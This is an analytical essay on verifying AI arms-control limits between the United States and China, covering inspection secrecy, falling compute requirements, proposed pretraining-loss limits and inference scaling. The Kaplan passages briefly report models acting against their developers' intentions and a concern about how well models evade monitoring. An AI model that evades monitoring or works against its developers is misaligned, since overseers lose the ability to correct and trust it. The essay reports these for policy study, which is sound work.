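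Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war. The arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The trade-off was clearly common, but showing that it decided each case is harder.

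### What inspectors would learn

Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because outsiders can see a warship and easily distinguish it from a civilian ship. A limit on cyber weapons would need very intrusive inspections, and an inspector who reads an exploit's code to check compliance also learns how to defeat it.

With AI, the information an inspector needs is at least partly separate from the information a rival could exploit. An inspector enforcing a compute threshold needs to know how many chips a state has and what they have been used for. Knowing the number of chips would not let a rival disable them. The most valuable secrets, the model weights and training methods, are in the same building, but the inspector does not have to report them.

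Chip records still reveal a good deal. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that a monitor could learn how quickly a state can mobilize its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Details of a training run could also show how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process. In a war, an enemy could use a list of data centers to choose targets, though satellite images already show where the largest ones are.

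How much a state has to reveal depends on the limit. If violations would be visible to satellites, states could agree to a ban with little or no access to each other's sites, much as they agreed to limit warships. Verifying lower compute thresholds requires inspectors, so the strictest limits may be the hardest for states to accept.

Coe and Vaynman make a similar comparison for nuclear material. A ban on producing it would require visits to a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning existing material into weapons could require visits to many military bases, where a small team could disguise the work as tests of ordinary explosives. Training a frontier model is more like producing the material, while adapting a finished model for military use is more like turning it into weapons.

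The same inspection can also be riskier for one state than for another. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a state with a free press and civilian-owned sites than for one whose government conceals most of its affairs. By that reasoning, China would reveal more military and political secrets than the United States. American companies might have more to lose commercially, since their best models are ahead of China's.

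### Daley's treaty and the demand for more access

Daley imagines a treaty between the United States and China under which a training run above a certain size would be legal only if the state declared it in advance and allowed monitoring. National laws would make laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A jointly run technical office would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could request access to a suspicious site. The two countries would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

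This treaty would give warning of large runs without stopping them. Daley thinks both governments might want that if neither expects a small lead to last. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading state would have little reason to warn its rival.

Even with a shared interest, two governments could get into a vicious circle. If one fears spying and restricts the data it provides, the other cannot be sure it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the second country could then use this doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which would give the first government more reason to fear spying.

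Better AI could help analysts find a forbidden run, but it could also help them work out secrets from harmless-looking records. A series of reports on total chip use might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if analysts combined it with satellite images, hiring and publications. Analysts could also store the records and analyze them again later with better AI. A state deciding what to hand over therefore has to guess what others could learn from it using future systems.

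Daley's main historical example is the 1963 negotiation over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. No technical expert had calculated either number. If there had been 70 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors had picked sites at random, they would have had a 4% chance of visiting the site of a given test with three inspections and a 10% chance with seven. Inspectors would have chosen sites more cleverly, but neither number could have removed all doubt, so the governments were in effect arguing about how much doubt to accept. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and in the end they banned only tests above ground,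 underwater and in space.

Opponents of a full ban also had a good technical argument, that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it worked depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the assumptions that most favored a cheater. Daley expects similar arguments about the size of hidden training run that monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly they must detect it. Estimates of the number of smuggled chips vary widely, so opponents could again choose the ones that best support their case.

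Nuclear test detection has since improved greatly, removing much of the technical doubt about verifying a ban. Baker reports that an international network of about 300 stations detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Yet the 1996 treaty banning all tests has not entered into force, because some countries that must ratify it have not.

### Separating compliance data from secrets

Daley's main proposal is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, so that nobody has to rely on inspectors to ignore what they were not supposed to see. The inspected state should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

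Cryptography offers some tools for limiting what inspectors learn. Lawfare describes methods by which one party runs agreed code on its private data and shows the other only the result, such as whether a training run stayed below the threshold, with assurance that it used the right code and data. But monitors can learn more by combining the answers to many such questions, so engineers would have to test how much information leaks over time. According to Daley, researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but it is still conjecture that a whole treaty system could withstand a hostile government. Filtering inspection results also would not limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

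Daley also wants experts from both sides to test monitoring systems together before their governments take fixed positions. One precedent is the international Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing ideas that negotiators later used in the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. AI changes too quickly for such a long process, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps starting unofficially.

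Filtering would help much less with cyber weapons. A total of chip-hours can be evidence of compliance without revealing any model weights, but there is no comparable total for exploits.

### The case for denial instead of a treaty

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole idea. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the industrial inputs to it, such as chips, factories, talent and energy. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". (The article discloses that Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, which its human authors edited.)

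They also expect China to cheat. They argue that a treaty would bind only the United States, because American courts would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party could ignore it. China is behind in chips and models and would gain from any rule that slowed everyone else down. They also doubt China's diplomacy is sincere. Its premier proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI in July 2025, and that November Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code for 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets.

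Cooperation might even spread the technology. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, and some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programs.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather use the concentrated supply chain to deny AI to rivals. They cite estimates that the West's control of key inputs will last five to ten years, and think good policy could make it last ten. They want the United States and its allies to restrict chips, manufacturing tools, software, cloud access and the movement of skilled people, while developing their own AI as fast as possible. This policy doesn't depend on an agreement with China, so it doesn't require China to accept inspections.

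Dodge and Hochberg's point about inventory is a good argument against limits on how states use a model, but a much weaker one against a limit on training, which can apply whatever the model is for. They maintain that inspectors cannot check or cap GPU-hours, but a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, and inspectors can count chips. Inspectors can also already confirm that chips are switched off, though checking exactly what running chips compute will take more work.

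Denial also depends on tracking chips. Dodge and Hochberg concede that current controls leak, citing fraud charges in Singapore over diverted servers and at least 11 Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. They see these leaks as evidence that nobody could enforce a treaty, but the leaks are at least as much evidence against denial, since chips are harder to track without China's cooperation.

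### What the nuclear record supports

Dodge and Hochberg say that the Soviet Union and Russia had an extremely poor record of keeping arms control treaties, but Baker's 2023 study finds that most observers think both superpowers largely complied with their nuclear arms treaties. Three of those treaties had extensive inspections, and under them there was only one accusation of a serious secret violation, which concerned a banned Russian missile. The United States made that accusation 26 years after the treaty took effect and later withdrew from the treaty. The two accounts partly concern different agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, which the Soviet Union broke, did not cover nuclear arms and had no verification.

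Baker cautions that the good record is limited evidence, because neither superpower seems to have tried the worst violation, building far more long-range weapons than a treaty allowed. Nobody knows whether monitors would have caught that in time.

For AI, Baker considers rules on large-scale training that inspectors would check with mechanisms built into the chips. The study compares each likely obstacle with its nuclear equivalent:

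- **Secrecy.** Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Hosts escorted inspectors and put covers over the parts of missiles that carry warheads. An IAEA report found no substantiated leak of the large amount of confidential information the agency had handled since 1970.
- **Cost.** By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting AI data centers would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections, or about the same.
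- **Lack of precedent.** The IAEA started with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The superpowers allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

Baker's conclusion that states could manage these problems depends on two preparations, neither of which is in place. Governments would need secure ways to check chips, and they would need to set up a limited system early, with powers they could expand quickly after a scare. The nuclear comparison may also understate how much a spy could gain, because a spy who copies a model's weights has the model, while one who learns a reactor's layout still has to build the reactor.

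Baker disagrees with Dodge and Hochberg partly about what inspectors could detect and what sensitive information inspections would expose. Tests on real chips and data centers can settle much of this disagreement, and the evidence so far favors Baker on large training runs.

They also differ over politics, which such tests cannot settle. Baker leaves aside whether a treaty would be desirable and most of the other reasons negotiations might fail. In Dodge and Hochberg's best historical example, other governments knew after the First World War that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles, but they lacked the will to stop it. Detecting a forbidden training run would be just as useless if nobody acted on it. Even if Dodge and Hochberg are wrong about what inspectors can see, they could still be right that there will be no treaty.

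### How far the United States and China have gone

The United States and China are at least discussing AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the current discussions to a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define "incident".

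The United States and China have not fully agreed on a name for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These exchanges could build useful technical contacts. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Daley expects the leading state to see little benefit in monitoring in this situation.

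Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for coordination on AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules on AI at the same summit. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

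That promise is the closest the two governments have come to a limit on AI, but they have announced no way to verify it, and doing so would be very hard. A satellite cannot show whether an officer or a program chose a target. To find out, an inspector would have to examine command systems that no military would open to a rival. The promise may have been easy to make partly because it required neither side to reveal anything.

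Neither the incident channel nor the dialogue limits AI. The channel depends on each side choosing to report its own accidents, and neither government has announced any right to inspect the other's data centers. Meanwhile, the United States is pursuing part of the denial policy that Dodge and Hochberg recommend. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

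Outside government, experts from both countries have gone further. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that each could check. They discuss three approaches that they consider complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and work with officials and companies. The paper binds neither government, but it shows Chinese and Western researchers working together on verification before any treaty exists. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

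## How better algorithms shrink what must be detected

Any agreement between the United States and China would have to last for years, and in that time developers would keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer chips. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises when researchers find better model designs, training procedures or data. With a method three times as efficient, a developer who needed 10^26 FLOP to train a model needs only 3.3 × 10^25, so the data center can have a third of the chips and draw a third of the power.

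Better algorithms undermine the premise that dangerous AI needs a large amount of compute. Chip registries, satellites and inspectors might keep finding sites of a given size as well as they do now. But each year a smaller site would be enough to train the same dangerous model, until the required site was too small to find.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a developer would need 1/9 of the original compute at the slow rate and 1/3,600 at the fast one.

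The slow rate is close to the main result of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted two standard collections of text, then fitted equations to separate the effect of larger models from that of better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. But the 90% confidence interval for the halving time ran from 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to a yearly fall of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. That interval covers Barnett's whole range.

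Predicting text is not the same as solving problems, and a method based on problem-solving gives higher rates. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. With every model on one scale, researchers can compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same level. The resulting estimates of efficiency gains were broadly consistent with earlier ones, but higher. They were probably higher in part because some training methods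 make a model much better at solving problems while hardly changing how well it predicts text.

Both studies compare models that developers had already trained. Developers with newer methods often had more compute too, so it is hard to tell how much the methods contributed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress about tenfold.

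Experiments avoid the problem by changing one thing at a time. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models using different combinations of published model-building recipes and public datasets, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over that period, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, which is below the bottom of Barnett's range. But Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, and they could test only what developers had made public.

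### From a large site to a shipping container

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. If the compute it needs falls by a factor of g each year, a 100-day run will fit on N H100-equivalents after

years = ln(29,000 ÷ N) ÷ ln(g)

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
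| 10,000, about the smallest that satellites reliably find | 1 year | 5 to 6 months | 3 months |
| 1,000, with chillers like a hospital's | 3.1 years | 1.5 years | 10 months |
| 100, which fit in a shipping container | 5.2 years | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 16, the most that the strictest proposal leaves unmonitored | 6.8 years | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |

Even at the slowest estimated rate, satellites stop being a reliable check on this capability within about a year. The choice of estimate matters more for chip tracking and inspections, which could remain useful for less than two years or nearly seven. A violator who can wait longer than 100 days gets below each size sooner.

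Developers already train some of the world's best models with this little compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often far less. He counted models that had advanced the frontier among them, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A site with about 0.15% of the world's AI chips could therefore train such a model in 100 days if its operators knew Anthropic's methods.

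McCandlish's statement also weakens a common defense of compute thresholds, that each year's best models will still need the most hardware. A compute threshold applies to a single training run, and a company can apparently reach the frontier with runs that are not especially large. The defense may still hold for a leading company's total chip use, which includes experiments and serving customers.

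### Why small sites may gain less

The table is based on the assumption that a better algorithm reduces compute needs by the same percentage at small and large sites. Gundlach and colleagues tested this and found that it was false for the innovations that mattered most.

The researchers started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and undid its modern improvements one at a time. For example, they went back to an older procedure for adjusting the weights, or an older way of keeping track of word order. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements, including the switch to Transformers from an older type of network called the LSTM, cut it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate reductions would have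 given 21.7-fold, so studies that multiply them can exaggerate progress.

Next, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gap between them changed with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, where switching to Transformers would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352. They calculated that a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. The other improvements they counted contributed a factor of about 2.6, for a combined reduction of roughly 3,360 times.

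Because these gains multiply, the researchers compared them on a logarithmic scale. The two innovations that depend on scale account for

ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360) ≈ 88%

of the total. At the small scale of their experiments, they estimate that all the innovations since 2012 add up to less than a 100-fold gain, even after allowing for better data and other changes they did not test. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period.

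If future innovations follow this pattern, someone with a few hidden chips will benefit less from them than the averages suggest. Gundlach and colleagues add that a limit on compute could slow algorithmic progress. Developers would gain less from new methods because they would have less hardware to run them on, and they might overlook a method that looks unimpressive in a small test. A compute threshold would then go out of date more slowly than the table implies.

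This helps a verifier less than it appears to, because the small scale in these experiments is far below anything a treaty would cover. A typical amount for the small-scale comparison is 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% utilization performs in 25 seconds. A shipping container with 100 H100-equivalents performs about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, which is 27 times the amount at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain. The container's owner would therefore get nearly all the benefit of Transformers and would miss only innovations that need much more compute. Nobody knows how many of those there will be.

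The estimate, which stops in 2023, is also sensitive to the LSTM trend, which the researchers extended far beyond the small models they tested. They ran no experiments on data and used other studies to estimate its contribution at about 3-fold. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain was measured over a different period and with a different test, but it came from models small enough for one H100 to train in about seven hours. If better data help small models that much, a small site gains more than Gundlach and colleagues allow for.

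They also show why past rates of efficiency improvement are a poor guide to future ones. Suppose a developer trains a series of modern models, using more compute each time but no new methods. The series would seem to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with ordinary Transformers. A violator today would start from current methods, so the improvement that matters to a treaty is how much future methods will outperform current ones.

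### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

New data suggest that progress has sped up since then. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Then do the same for every other token in the text, take the negative logarithm of each probability, and average:

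loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on code from OpenAI's own codebase, which is more predictable than ordinary writing. So GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. More recent models have a loss below 0.8, which means a probability above 45%.

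Two days later, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. The ratio could be from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

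If better algorithms caused the change, the times in the table may be too long. We can't tell from the data whether they did, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the improvement came from using more compute. This matters for verification because outsiders might be able to see a company use more chips, but they can't see it use the same chips better.

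One explanation for the fall is that AI may have begun to speed up the research that improves it. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027. The LessWrong user gw offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and around March 2026 finished a model, code-named Spud, that its president described as two years of research coming together at once. The company could then apply the delayed improvements and spare computing power in quick succession. On this account, the fall is largely a one-time catch-up and came partly from more chips.

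The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but acknowledges that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. But that change came long before 2026, so it would not explain a bend in February of that year.

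The loss curve Anthropic published on December 4 gives some support to the catch-up theory. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's view that this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic had less catching up to do and its trend changed less, as gw's account would predict. But Anthropic seems to have sped up too, so delays at OpenAI probably aren't the whole explanation.

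METR and Epoch AI each publish a broader index of capability that combines many tests, and neither index shows a change in trend in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss does. In a note of December 5, three METR researchers offer a possible explanation. A model's test scores depend both on its pretraining and on how well it uses additional output, such as long written reasoning, to work out an answer. OpenAI's models have relied on these two factors in different proportions over time. The indexes let models write as much as they need, so better use of output can raise scores while loss barely moves, and a sudden fall in loss need not make scores rise any faster.

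An earlier episode fits this pattern. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length. OpenAI's loss was hardly changing at the time. A verifier who relied on either measure alone would have missed one of the two accelerations.

### Limits on loss instead of compute

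Pachocki published the data to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until researchers could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet an agreed milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. A model in that range gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 50%.

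A loss limit is attractive because better algorithms don't make it obsolete. A developer who doubles training efficiency can build a better model without crossing a compute threshold, but that model has a lower loss and reaches a loss limit sooner. Loss also tracks capability more closely than compute does, at least among models trained in similar ways.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but finds three drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives the details:

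- Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, against 149 for o3. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.
- A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. Avoiding the limit in this way would cost almost nothing.
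- A limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in the exercises it uses for this training contributed to some recent incidents.

Lorica mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies waiting at the limit could use the time to find better ways to train. Kaplan would therefore track three things alongside loss: how capable models are once trained, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

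Pachocki conceded some of the problems, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its tokens total 70 for each. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the first reports a loss of 0.70 per token and the second 0.54. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of the training data.

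Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a loss limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. They agree that developers could game it. For example, they say one could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would be high and the limit would not stop it.

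Between rival states, verification is a bigger problem than any of these. A developer measures loss inside its own laboratory, and satellites can't detect the result. Developers could use identical buildings and chips to train models with very different losses. At a declared site, inspectors could run the model on text they chose, using computers both sides trust, and re-run parts of the training to confirm that the site had produced that model. This would take little compute. Inspectors would still have to rule out the tricks that Kaplan and Larsen and colleagues describe, and they couldn't test a model trained at a site they didn't know about.

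A treaty that limits loss would therefore need all the chip tracking and inspections that a compute threshold needs, plus access to the models themselves. Pachocki and Kaplan are writing about companies that pace their own development, and those companies can start by relying on trust and published figures. For states that do not trust each other, a loss limit would be more useful as an extra check at monitored sites than as a replacement for a compute limit.

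### Lower thresholds and restrictions on research

Governments could keep the compute threshold and lower it as algorithms improve. A lower threshold still limits something physical, so inspectors could in principle verify it, but each reduction makes verification harder. Suppose a treaty first banned training runs above 10^27 FLOP, which satellites could detect. To keep banning the same capability, the parties would have to lower the limit to 10^24 FLOP after about six years if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, after three years at 10-fold, or after 20 months at 60-fold. Verifying a limit of 10^24 FLOP would depend almost entirely on chip records and inspectors.

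The parties could write automatic reductions in the threshold into the treaty to avoid renegotiating it every year, but they would have to guess the rate. The treaty would permit dangerous models if they guessed too low, and would soon ban ordinary commercial ones if they guessed too high. They also could not keep lowering the threshold indefinitely. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

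To prevent that, governments could restrict research that improves efficiency. Barnett expects they would need some such restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months. Ideally, the rules would cover only work that makes AI more capable in general. Inspectors could track the relevant researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

Such a rule would be hard to verify for much the same reasons as a limit on cyber weapons. A new training method fits in a short document, and a researcher can memorize it and leave the country. Researchers could also move to a state that refuses to cooperate. Governments that keep inspectors out of military data centers would probably keep them out of secret research programs too, and a state without such a program would struggle to prove that it had none.

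Barnett argues that because relatively few people can advance the frontier of AI, other governments might notice if a state recruited many of the best for a secret project. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that controlling chips could also help. If the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only at large scale, researchers need many chips to discover them, and inspectors who control access to large clusters can prevent some of the research without reading researchers' notes. Such controls would not stop work on methods whose benefits appear in small experiments, such as the better datasets in Patel and Han's study.

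Both advantages shrink if AI can do the research. A government would need to recruit fewer scientists, and inspectors would have fewer to interview. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could rapidly improve algorithms just by running, without a new training run that would trigger a compute threshold.

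## Capability gained while a model runs

An operator can improve an AI model's performance on a task without changing its weights by giving it more compute to work with, which is called inference scaling. A limit on training doesn't restrict inference scaling, however low the limit is, so Barnett lists it among the developments that could undermine compute thresholds, and rates it almost impossible to reverse. But the extra compute comes from chips, so how well an operator can hide it depends on how many chips a dangerous task uses and for how long.

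### Longer reasoning, more attempts and teams

The simplest method is to let the model write more before it answers. A language model produces one token at a time and does a limited amount of computation for each, so a model that answers immediately does little computation on a hard problem. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, in which it can split the problem into steps, find a mistake and try another approach.

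An operator can also run the model on the same problem many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 59 attempts. Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one worked. A programmer can check code by running it, and an attacker knows whether an attempt got into the network, but it is much harder to tell whether a business plan will work.

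Several copies of a model can also divide up a job. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), based on trials that used more than 20 billion tokens, describes an OpenAI model that can direct other AI agents, evaluate their work, and keep track of a single job over billions of tokens.

In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 model on abstract puzzles with two different amounts of compute. The model scored 75.7% within a $10,000 compute limit and 87.5% with 172 times the compute, according to the foundation's co-founder, François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). The extra compute roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 got wrong, and each doubling added about 1.6 percentage points on average. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, had scored 5%, but o3 had trained on the test's public examples.

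Sometimes the software around a model matters more. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a later version of the test with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with a different adapter, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model was the same both times, so a verifier could not have predicted the difference from the size of its training run.

### Reinforcement learning is still training

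Models need training to make good use of a long chain of thought. OpenAI trained o3 and its relatives with what it calls large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes the exercises as problems that a program can grade automatically. In outline:

1. The developer gives a pretrained model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a coding task with tests.
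2. The model makes many attempts, each with its own chain of thought.
3. The program grades them.
4. The training software adjusts the weights to make the kind of reasoning that succeeded more likely.

Anthropic has thousands of environments for such exercises, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

All this happens before release and changes the weights, so an inspector can count it in FLOP like any other training. A treaty that limits total training compute covers it, but a cap on pretraining compute, such as Scher and Thiergart's working example, does not.

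Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognize than pretraining. While a model attempts its training tasks, the chips do the same work as when they answer customers, and separate groups of chips can do this work without constantly exchanging data. An inspector who relied on power readings or on limits to data exchange could mistake much of the training for ordinary inference. To be certain which it was, the inspector would have to find out whether the output went to a customer or to a program that updates the model's weights.

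Anthropic's figures for OpenAI's models show how much a pretraining limit could miss. Kaplan compares their pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's own index of capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the approximate values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

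GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 is clearly better than GPT-4o at predicting text, but scored only 10 points higher. Three Claude models that Anthropic released in 2024 and 2025 were also almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Lorica attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning presumably explains much of the rest, but the two effects cannot be separated using the scores, because reinforcement learning taught o3 to reason at length. The distinction matters for a treaty because inspectors could count the reinforcement learning as training, but not the reasoning that o3 does for its users. A limit on loss would cover neither. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does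 not improve loss.

Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's nearly flat pretraining loss that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. During that time, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster. A treaty that held pretraining loss at GPT-4's level might have prevented very little of this progress.

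### Heavy use needs many chips

Large-scale inference is still easy to see. Latent.Space puts the cost of GPT-6 Astra working as an AI engineer at under $6 an hour. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, as assumed from here on, $6 pays for two chips. A company running 10,000 such agents around the clock would need about 20,000 chips. If these were H100s, they would draw about 26 MW, enough for satellites to find the site unless it was well hidden.

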